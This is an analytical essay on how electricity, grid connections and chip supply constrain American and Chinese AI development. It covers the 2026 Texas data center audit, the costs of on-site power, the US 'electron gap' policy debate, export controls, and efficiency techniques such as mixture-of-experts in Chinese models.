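On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid, which covers most of the state. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes the order as an immediate pause on approvals. ERCOT then said it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

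The pause may be short. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT aims to file its audit on 10 December, about four months after the order, though ERCOT doesn't yet know how long its connection studies will be delayed. The law firm Pillsbury notes that state regulators have let ERCOT keep processing projects in the meantime.

The queue is a poor measure of demand. Data centers account for about 90% of the 474 GW of new requests in Texas, or 427 GW, which is nearly the average output of all American power plants. Experts cited by Techstrong IT say speculative proposals have inflated the requests. The audit is supposed to correct for this.

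National forecasts are also hard to interpret. Morgan Stanley expects the United States to be 47 GW short of power by 2028, even after counting on-site gas turbines and reopened nuclear plants, according to the University of Washington essay. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would take about 30 GW. The American share would be roughly 21 GW if it matches the country's 72% share of computing power.

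On those figures, American AI would need about 30 GW more by 2028, which is less than Morgan Stanley's 47 GW shortfall alone. Morgan Stanley must therefore be counting other data centers too, or expecting much faster growth than Anthropic's minimum. Either way, the shortfall isn't an estimate of how much AI computing will go without power.

### Sites that developers built anyway

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures IT power, the electricity available for computing hardware. A site's total power, including cooling, is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power.

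| Date | Largest American AI site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

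The record has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. That pace and the construction times both suggest that developers didn't have to wait five to seven years for the grid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. But the hub tracks only projects that reached construction, so its data leave out those that developers abandoned earlier for lack of power.

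Some sites are behind schedule. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had probably done so by November. Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, due in March, and Meta's Prometheus, due in May, had probably not. Neither was among the three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so each had less IT power than Abilene's 824 megawatts. That is just under 1 GW of total power, assuming total power is 1.2 times IT power.

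The delays are six to eight months or more, and Epoch AI doesn't say whether power, chips or construction caused them. Its estimates can also be wrong by a factor of 1.4, which is enough to change whether either site meets the threshold.

### What it costs to get around a slow grid

Ostrovsky (2026), in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that companies that can afford AI chips can probably afford power too, because energy costs little compared with the hardware. Epoch AI had already argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought, although in a 2024 study it had expected power to be the first constraint on scaling.

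The $18 billion of H100s at a 1 GW site lose about $370 million of their value every month if they last four years, whether or not they are running. The electricity to run them costs about $58 million a month, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is only about 13% of the combined cost, and its share would be even smaller if servers and buildings were included.

| Choice for a 1 GW site | Extra cost |
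|---|---|
| Leave the chips idle until the grid is ready | $370 million a month |
| Pay twice the normal price for electricity | $58 million a month |
| Build gas plants on site | about $3.6 billion once |
| Accept interruptions for 0.25% of the year's energy | about $1 million a month in idle chips |

The gas figure is based on Epoch AI's earlier estimate that gas plants would add about 20% to the hardware bill. That is about what it costs to leave the chips idle for ten months, so a developer that expects a longer wait saves money by building its own plant. The true break-even point is probably earlier, since the plant also replaces electricity the developer would have had to buy.

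A developer in a hurry can start on rented generators and whatever the grid can supply before its power plant is built. It can then add permanent turbines as they arrive and keep the generators as backup once the full grid connection is ready. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, did much of this at its first Colossus site in Memphis. According to CSIS, it rented gas generators that trucks could deliver. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* describes the result as a grid connection paired with large gas turbines on site.

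Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 megawatts online there in 122 days, enough for 100,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that others had told the company to expect 24 months. If so, xAI saved about 20 months, though the 24-month estimate covered the whole building, not only the power supply.

Other companies also plan to build power plants for data centers. Developers plan 80 GW of gas plants in Texas, nearly half of them to supply data centers directly, according to Canary Media, which doubts the demand will materialize. Williams, a gas pipeline company, has $5.1 billion of projects to supply data centers, including a gas plant for Meta in Ohio, The Information reports. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that developers of the largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their own power.

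On-site gas has limits too. Manufacturers have a multiyear backlog of turbine orders, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*, so a developer that ordered late may wait as long for turbines as for a grid connection. Turbines can also pollute the air nearby. Nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby parts of Memphis spiked after xAI installed its turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

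Interruptible connections are the cheapest way around the queue. Ostrovsky reports that the existing grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, all at times of peak demand, which is equivalent to shutting a site down for 22 hours a year. A training run could lose that much time without much harm, but operators would have to save the model and restart tens of thousands of chips on short notice. Ostrovsky notes that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. PJM is developing a similar plan called "connect and manage."

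A power delay affects a developer only once the chips and building are ready. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a data center and installing racks takes about 150 days after the roof is finished, so power that arrives during those five months does not delay training. Power that arrives later puts the developer behind its rivals. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that is six months late can train only half as large a model as a rival that finished on time.

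Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They can still borrow, and Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

### Whether chips are ample

American developers don't have all the chips they want, although the usual claim also assumes they do. Nvidia had a reported $500 billion of orders waiting in late 2025, and SK hynix had sold its entire HBM output through 2026, according to the blog post *Ten things I'm thinking about AI* (2025). At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $500 billion would buy 20 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

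Nvidia can't shorten the queue for its chips alone, because it depends on a few suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and on TSMC for packaging. The IEA says bottlenecks across the supply chain make the highest near-term forecasts of data center demand less likely, despite booming investment.

A backlog of chip orders can exist even when power is the binding constraint, because buyers order more than a year ahead. A company that expects its power connection in 2028 may order its chips in 2027. Reports of idle and sold-out chips can both be true, because one developer may lack power for its chips while another has a powered hall and no chips.

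The shortages of chips and power also affect each other. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, while its electrical power has doubled every ten. Computing per watt has therefore grown about 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's figure for how fast AI hardware is becoming more efficient. A developer that can't get the newest chips gets less training out of the power it has.

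American developers have to wait for the best chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, but Chinese developers can't legally buy them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 18% of the power of xAI's Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity.

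### One run and the whole country

Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by that 7%. If they all trained one model for 100 days at 35% utilization, they could perform about 3.5e27 FLOP, more than seven times the estimate for Grok-3. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so none of the three is likely to use all of it for one run.

A national power shortage would affect the largest run only if the leading developer couldn't find enough power for it. If American AI had only 25 GW in 2028, half of what Anthropic said it would need, a leading developer with a third of that power could use a third of its share, about 2.8 GW, for its largest run. That is roughly the total power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site on Epoch AI's list.

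The shortage would hurt other users first, including smaller developers and companies that want to serve more customers. It could still limit the largest training run if the leading developer gave more of its power to inference, which brings in revenue immediately.

The size of single sites may be a closer limit. The largest site's computing power doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs outside China had been growing 4.8-fold a year. A developer can make up the difference for a while by using more of a site or training for longer. Growth would slow further if only the planned sites in the table were built, with power doubling every 17 months between October 2026 and May 2028. However, Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, and SpaceXAI projected that Colossus 2 would take just 12 months to build, so a site where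 construction hasn't started yet could be the largest by 2028.

Later in the decade, a single power plant may not be able to supply the largest training runs. Ostrovsky says these could need 10 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, and the largest plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. Developers could then train one model across several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI has described a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

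## The electricity race in American AI policy

American officials and companies argue that leading in AI takes computing power, that computing power takes electricity, and that China adds far more generating capacity than the United States, so America must build faster. Since January 2025, people in Washington have used this argument to support quicker permits, power plants on federal land, more gas and coal, and limits on what states can block. The premises are largely true, but the conclusion holds only if a lack of generating capacity is what slows American developers. Most of the evidence points to slow grid connections instead.

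### From the energy emergency to the "electron gap"

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (White House, 2025), warned that demand from "the next generation of technology" would soon make the country's energy shortage worse. The order names neither AI nor China, but *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* (Behr and Kirkland, 2025) already linked it to the technology industry's needs.

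Trump ordered agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, including those on federal land, and to seek faster approvals under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act. He blamed "dangerous State and local policies" in the Northeast and on the West Coast. The order's definition of energy includes coal, oil, gas, uranium, geothermal heat and hydropower, but not wind or solar.

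Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a broader case to Congress that year. The Straits Times reported that he testified America needed "energy in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever" to win the AI race against China.

China became central to the argument in July 2025, when the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan contrasts China's rapid grid construction with American energy capacity that has "stagnated since the 1970s". That is an exaggeration, since by OpenAI's figures the United States added 51 gigawatts (GW) in 2024 to a total of about 1,250 GW, an increase of 4% before retirements.

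On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centers and their power plants. He also promised that the United States would build as much new capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump’s AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. China added about 540 GW in 2025, more than ten times the American total for 2024.

E&E News' *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* reported that the plan also called for withholding funding from states that hinder AI development. *The Weakest Link*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the plan relied on the January emergency to fast-track power for data centers. The plan also told agencies to find federal and military sites where developers could build.

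OpenAI popularized the phrase "electron gap", using it in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) in September and in an October letter to the White House science office from Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW, and proposed a national target of 100 GW a year. In *Seizing the AI opportunity*, a public post about the proposals, OpenAI wrote that "electrons are the new oil".

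Besides power plants, Lehane asked for faster environmental reviews and more federal authority to approve transmission lines that states have blocked. He also wanted a manufacturing tax credit extended to AI data centers and a national reserve of copper and other materials. In September, OpenAI had also sought federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. It wanted priority access to gas turbines and transformers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move some orders ahead of others.

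### What the gigawatt comparison leaves out

The yearly totals include solar farms and coal plants alike at their maximum output, which overstates China's additions because about 80% of what it added in 2025 was wind and solar. With wind and solar counted at their average output and new thermal plants at their maximum, China added about 155 GW, less than a third of its reported total.

The American total would shrink too, since much of it was also solar, so China would still lead. China's new thermal plants alone had more capacity than everything the United States built the year before.

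OpenAI's target is ambiguous for the same reason. If the 100 GW were all solar with China's average output, it would supply an average of 16 GW, while 100 GW of gas plants running 80% of the time would supply 80 GW. American AI may need roughly 30 GW more by 2028, though Lehane also meant the target to cover other demand and retiring plants.

China also builds power capacity for its whole economy, including factories, electric cars and heating. Its energy regulator expects computing to account for only a sixth of the growth in electricity demand through 2030. Chinese data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity, according to Global Times' *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*. American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of a much smaller total. The same article gives projections in which Chinese data centers use more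 electricity than American ones by 2030, about 800 terawatt-hours to 649, but the Chinese figure is at the high end of published forecasts.

China already generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, but by Epoch AI's count it has only about a seventh as much AI computing power. Elon Musk has still predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing, partly because it generates more electricity.

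In FedScoop's *Energy supply is the key to the AI race with China*, former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad also blame a lack of electricity for lower AI adoption in the United States, where 65% of companies use generative AI, compared with 83% in China. But American data centers were already using more electricity than Chinese ones, so a shortage of power is an unlikely explanation.

### More power does not produce chips

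Chinese AI developers are short of chips, so their largest training run would have been no smaller if China had added half the generating capacity it did in 2025.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input, and names energy, data and talent alongside computing power. Its recommendation that the United States lead in all of them doesn't follow, because adding to an input that isn't scarce doesn't improve the result. Global Times compares the race to a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and suggests that the limiting input in the United States is electricity. The same reasoning implies that China's limiting input is chips.

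### Where the American delays are

American developers wait mainly for grid connections and equipment. The Straits Times cites International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Lehane wrote that one line in the Midwest took 13 years.

The economist Dana Golden points out in *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics* that the United States added 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s. China has built more in fifteen years than the United States has in its entire history. Golden calls the common explanation, that America sends lawyers to an engineering fight, "true, but shallow". The American grid grew as a patchwork over many decades, while China built most of its grid recently,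 under central direction and with newer technology.

Faster permits would therefore remove only part of the delay. The National Environmental Policy Act, a common target of reformers, requires federal agencies to review only projects that they approve or fund, or that use federal land, so many private sites need few such reviews. Faster permits also wouldn't increase the number of electricians, and Lehane estimated that OpenAI's own plans would require 20% of the country's existing workforce in some skilled trades over five years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China, so building faster could temporarily make it more dependent on its rival.

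The OpenAI proposal that best fits the evidence is Lehane's modest request that regulators connect data centers sooner if they agree to reduce their power use when the grid is strained. The company had written in September that it was already using and designing systems that could take training runs offline at short notice. If those systems work at scale, they resolve the main doubt about interruptible connections.

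Although OpenAI was warning of a power shortage, Lehane also reported that it had announced sites for nearly 7 GW of its Stargate data center project and was ahead of schedule in securing 10 GW. These were commitments, not working data centers.

### The case for building anyway

Supporters can reply that a lead in chips may disappear in a few years, while a grid takes a decade to build. Epoch AI's estimates give this some support. They show Nvidia's lead over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If the ratio kept falling at that rate, the lead would be gone around 2031, before some transmission lines begun today are finished.

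That extrapolation is crude, and McGuire predicts the opposite in a forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, with Huawei's output falling further behind Nvidia's through 2027.

Even a small chance that China closes the gap may justify starting early on transmission lines and transformer factories, which take the longest to build. It is a weaker reason to relax environmental reviews of gas plants, because companies can build those faster once they have the turbines. The United States could also build too much if demand for AI is lower than expected, and households might then pay for unneeded plants.

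### Who gains, and what it implies for export controls

Many who make the argument would profit from the policies they use it to support. OpenAI asked for tax credits and loan guarantees that would lower its costs. Power The Future, an energy advocacy group, celebrated the AI Action Plan for adopting many of its priorities, including federal land for power development and more baseload plants, which run around the clock.

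The plan favors fossil fuels over renewables, according to Latitude Media's *What Trump's AI Action Plan says about energy*. China's example hardly supports that preference, because most of the capacity it adds is wind and solar. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* observed that OpenAI's 100 GW target would require America to invest more heavily in the electrical industries that China has backed for two decades.

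China's ample electricity can be used to argue for or against controls on chip exports. If China can use cheap power to make up for weaker chips, the controls achieve less, and American companies lose sales for little benefit. But the evidence better fits the view that chips are the one thing China lacks. In that case the controls matter more, because China already has the electricity to run any chips it receives.

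Nvidia had a strong interest in the first reading. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and cited its cheap electricity. He lobbied against the controls and helped win back access to the Chinese market by December 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Customers headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion, or 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, which probably includes chips for their data centers abroad.

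The administration has taken both positions. Its Action Plan called for more electricity and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Five months later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and in November 2026 his Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.

### Electricity bills and the 2026 law

By late 2026, the argument competed with anger over electricity prices, which had risen 39% in five years, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centers became an issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.

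The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that senators from both parties had introduced in September, came up for debate a week later. "Remember, China will take any Data Center that we don't want", Trump wrote as he urged the Senate to pass it, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. But China can't legally buy the Blackwell chips that would fill such a data center. If an American town refuses a project, the chips will probably go to another state or to a country where American rules allow their export.

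The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November, and Congress had given final approval by 1 December, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). The bill speeds up approvals for power plants and transmission lines and directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. The Sierra Club and tribal groups opposed it, and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon said it "opens the gates to a flood of natural gas". The research firm Rhodium Group expected it to make data centers less reliant on gas, because better transmission would let more of them use an increasingly clean grid instead of their own gas plants.

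The industry says its members already cover their own costs. Josh Levi, who leads the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that its members were committed to paying their full cost of service, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The group objects to rules that apply only to data centers.

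The new charges look affordable. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. That averages $5.5 billion a year, less than 1% of the nearly $700 billion that the four largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

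## Design choices that save computing power

A more efficient model can make up for some missing chips, which cheap electricity can't do. Chinese developers have cut the arithmetic, memory and network traffic that their models need, and they publish many of their methods. Their largest reported saving comes from mixture-of-experts models, which can be trained with about a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of similar quality. But American developers can use the same designs, so most of these savings do little to close the gap between the two countries.

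### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks a few experts for each token, so most of the parameters are not used for that token. The model in *Kimi K2* (2025) has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with a hypothetical dense model of the same total size, trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens. It uses the token formula and about 10 bytes of training memory per parameter.

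| | Dense model | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Arithmetic per token | 4.0e12 FLOP | 2.2e11 FLOP |
| Whole run | 6.0e25 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Time on 2,048 H800s, same utilization | about 980 days | 54 days |
| Memory for parameters | 6.7 terabytes | 6.7 terabytes |

DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design does 18 times less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size but saves no memory, because every expert has to be available in case a token needs it. V3's parameters alone would fill 84 H800 GPUs. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need the same arithmetic as V3 and fit on five.

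The experts also sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each other data for every token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, estimate that V3 sends each token to nine experts in every layer, as about 7,000 numbers of three bytes each. That is roughly 190 kilobytes per layer, or 11.5 megabytes over 61 layers, each time the model processes a token. DeepSeek found that its chips would need about as much time to send this data as to do the arithmetic.

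Comparing models of equal size overstates the saving, because a parameter that few tokens use adds less to a model's ability than one that every token uses. It is fairer to compare models of similar quality. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per training token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, almost ten times as many, and say V3 performs at least comparably. V3 is also newer, so better data and training methods probably account for part of the saving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token and matched a dense model with 70 billion, which is a saving of about fivefold.

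### Cheaper attention

Attention is the step in which a model computes how much each earlier token matters for the current one. While a model writes an answer, it stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses these numbers before storing them. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. At those sizes, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation would take 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

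Unlike compression, sparse attention lets the model consider only a limited selection of earlier tokens. DeepSeek used it in V3.2, and in V4 it merged groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and then selected among those. Some layers merge much larger groups and skip the selection, and the most recent tokens are never merged. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), generating a token after a million tokens of text takes V4-Pro 27% of the arithmetic and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. The saving is smaller on short texts, where attention is a smaller part of the work.

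Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text, however long it is. The other 24 use a form of latent attention.

The savings from sparse attention depend on the chip. On the Shenzhen team's Ascend chips, most of this step was spent moving data. Meituan changed the selection method for LongCat-2.0 so that its chips could read memory in long continuous stretches.

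These methods mainly make it cheaper to run a model. They help training indirectly, by freeing chips and by speeding up reinforcement learning.

### Training on 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of V3's arithmetic, which doubled the H800's theoretical speed and halved the memory those numbers take up. Because 8 bits cover a narrow range, one unusually large number can cause the others in its group to be rounded away. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of numbers separately and added up the results in a more precise format. It kept attention, the master copy of the parameters and some other sensitive parts in longer formats. In tests on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, by less than 0.25%.

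Training in 8-bit precision could in theory have doubled V3's speed, but its overall speed shows little sign of that. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the run took 3.7e24 FLOP, or 39% of what its chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. Meta reached 38% with Llama 3.1 405B, presumably without 8-bit training, since Zhao and colleagues say no large open model before V3 had used it. V3's heavier traffic between chips and the H800's slower links may have cancelled out the extra speed.

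### Schedules for slow links

DeepSeek designed V3's training around the H800's slow links. It avoided tensor parallelism, which depends on fast links, and had the chips calculate on one batch of text while data for another was in transit.

DeepSeek also changed how V3 chooses experts, spreading the 256 experts in each layer over eight machines and letting each token use experts on at most four of them. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and faster links inside the machine carry it to the experts. The four-machine limit halves the traffic between machines in the worst case. In exchange, up to 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores handle communication instead of arithmetic.

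V4 uses a more flexible schedule, in which chips begin computing on a small group of experts as soon as that group's data arrives, while the next group's data is still on its way. DeepSeek tested the schedule on Nvidia and Huawei chips and reports that it makes inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and up to 1.96 times as fast for tasks such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast the links between chips have to be. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. A chip computing at 1e15 FLOP per second would therefore need about 160 gigabytes per second, and faster links would add little. DeepSeek got roughly that speed from the H800's links inside a machine, but about a quarter of it between machines.

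### Predicting several tokens at once

A language model normally generates one token per step. V3 has a small extra layer that predicts the token after next, and the main model checks that prediction during its next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of the predictions are right, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. This mostly shortens the wait for each answer. It slightly lowers the chips' total output, so it doesn't save computing power.

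DeepSeek also hoped that predicting further ahead would teach the model more from each token of training text, but it is unclear whether this saves computing power. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the extra predictions lengthen training and that DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with and without them didn't count the added time.

### Looking things up

A lookup table like the one in LongCat-2.0 replaces some of the arithmetic that models use to recognize common phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced DeepSeek's version, Engram. In one experiment, DeepSeek enlarged the table to 18.5 billion of a model's 39.5 billion parameters without increasing the model's computation budget. That experiment used only 262 billion training tokens, less than 2% of V3's, so it is weak evidence about large models.

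LongCat-2.0 is a larger test, with a table of 135 billion parameters, about 8% of the model's total. Meituan claims that putting parameters in the table works better than using them for more experts, provided that the model already has so many experts that more would add little and that the table holds only a limited share of the parameters.

For Chinese developers, who are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main attraction may be that the table can be kept in cheaper, slower memory. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) explains that this is possible because the system can fetch entries ahead of time. LongCat's table would take up 270 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than the HBM of four Ascend 910Bs.

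### What the savings add up to

The reported savings can't simply be multiplied together, because they apply to different stages. Mixture of experts, 8-bit numbers and better schedules save computing power in pre-training, while most of the other design choices save it when running the finished model.

Moonshot gives one of the few combined figures for efficiency gains. It says K3's architecture, training methods and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. The figure doesn't separate their contributions.

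K3 also used much more computing power than K2. Training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took 3.0e24 FLOP by the token formula, and estimates for K3 are four to eight times higher. If Moonshot's figure is right, the larger run contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

### Whether the richer side gains as much

In April 2026, Epoch AI argued that efficiency closes a gap in computing power only if it helps the developer with less computing power more than the one with more. If an American developer has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one, a 2.5-fold saving by the Chinese developer shrinks the effective gap to fourfold. The gap returns to tenfold once the American developer adopts the same method. The Chinese developer could hold it at fourfold only by staying one such improvement ahead, and Moonshot took about a year to achieve the one in K3.

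Published methods do spread to the United States. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, and an OpenAI research leader, Jerry Tworek, credited it with speeding up the reinforcement learning research of most American labs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). Mixture of experts is now common in several countries:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
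|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| A.X K2 | SKT (South Korea) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba (China) | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI (United States) | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |

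*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for the two smallest models. OpenAI's larger active share doesn't show that the company is less efficient, because GPT-OSS-20B is a small model. American companies don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use more arithmetic than necessary.

Finding new methods also takes computing power. To check that 8-bit training was safe, DeepSeek trained models on about 1 trillion tokens each. At the size of its older V2 model, which takes 155 billion FLOP per token, one such run uses about 1.6e23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's total. The comparison also needs a 16-bit run, which brings the total to about 8%. Zhao and colleagues say that testing every technique at full scale would be prohibitively expensive, so DeepSeek tries most of them on small models first. A richer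 developer can test more ideas, and at larger scales.

Epoch AI adds that some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more computing power as runs get larger, which favours whoever has the most chips. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. It concluded that Chinese developers probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, but acknowledged that its evidence was limited and that a large breakthrough could change this.

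A few savings are more useful to developers with weaker hardware. V3's routing rule helps more on an H800 than on an H100, and a lookup table helps more when a developer can't get enough HBM. But these methods recover only part of what the weaker hardware lost, so they don't give a Chinese developer an advantage over a rival with better chips.

### Whether scarcity drives invention

Hugging Face argues the opposite, that a shortage of chips "likely" pushed Chinese developers toward latent attention and GRPO. Epoch AI accepts part of this argument. A developer with few chips has more reason to try an unproven design, and a failure wastes more computing power when the run is many times larger. MiniMax and Alibaba, for example, built commercial models on linear attention, which needs less computing power than the standard method but which many developers considered risky.

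Epoch AI replies that the most important inventions, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power. Both claims may be right. The American inventions mostly showed developers what was worth using computing power on, while the Chinese ones mostly made a known approach more efficient.

The network design of DeepSeek's V3 cluster could have linked 16,384 chips, Zhao and colleagues write, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Eight times as many chips would have allowed a training run eight times as large. The shortage would have left DeepSeek better off only if it led the company to an eightfold saving in computing power that it wouldn't have found otherwise. Mixture of experts might save that much compared with a dense model, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical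 Report* cites GShard, a mixture-of-experts system that Google researchers published before the October 2022 export controls.

### Whether the export controls caused these designs

The evidence is strongest for the communication methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek limited V3's routing and avoided tensor parallelism because of the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules. V4 is a partial test of this explanation, because DeepSeek dropped the routing limit and probably trained the model on Blackwells, which have links several times faster. But V4's new schedule also tolerates slower links, so better software alone might explain the change.

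Mixture of experts is much weaker evidence that export controls shaped design choices. Mistral and SKT, a South Korean telecom company, both adopted it without facing American controls. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives fixed hardware limits as a reason for SKT's design, which points to scarcity in general and not to export controls. OpenAI also uses mixture of experts, despite having more computing power than almost anyone.

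*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted toward topics such as compression and cheaper inference, relative to other countries. The paper describes this as an association and doesn't claim that the controls caused it. Cause is hard to establish because OpenAI released ChatGPT within weeks of the controls, which gave researchers everywhere a reason to work on cheaper language models.

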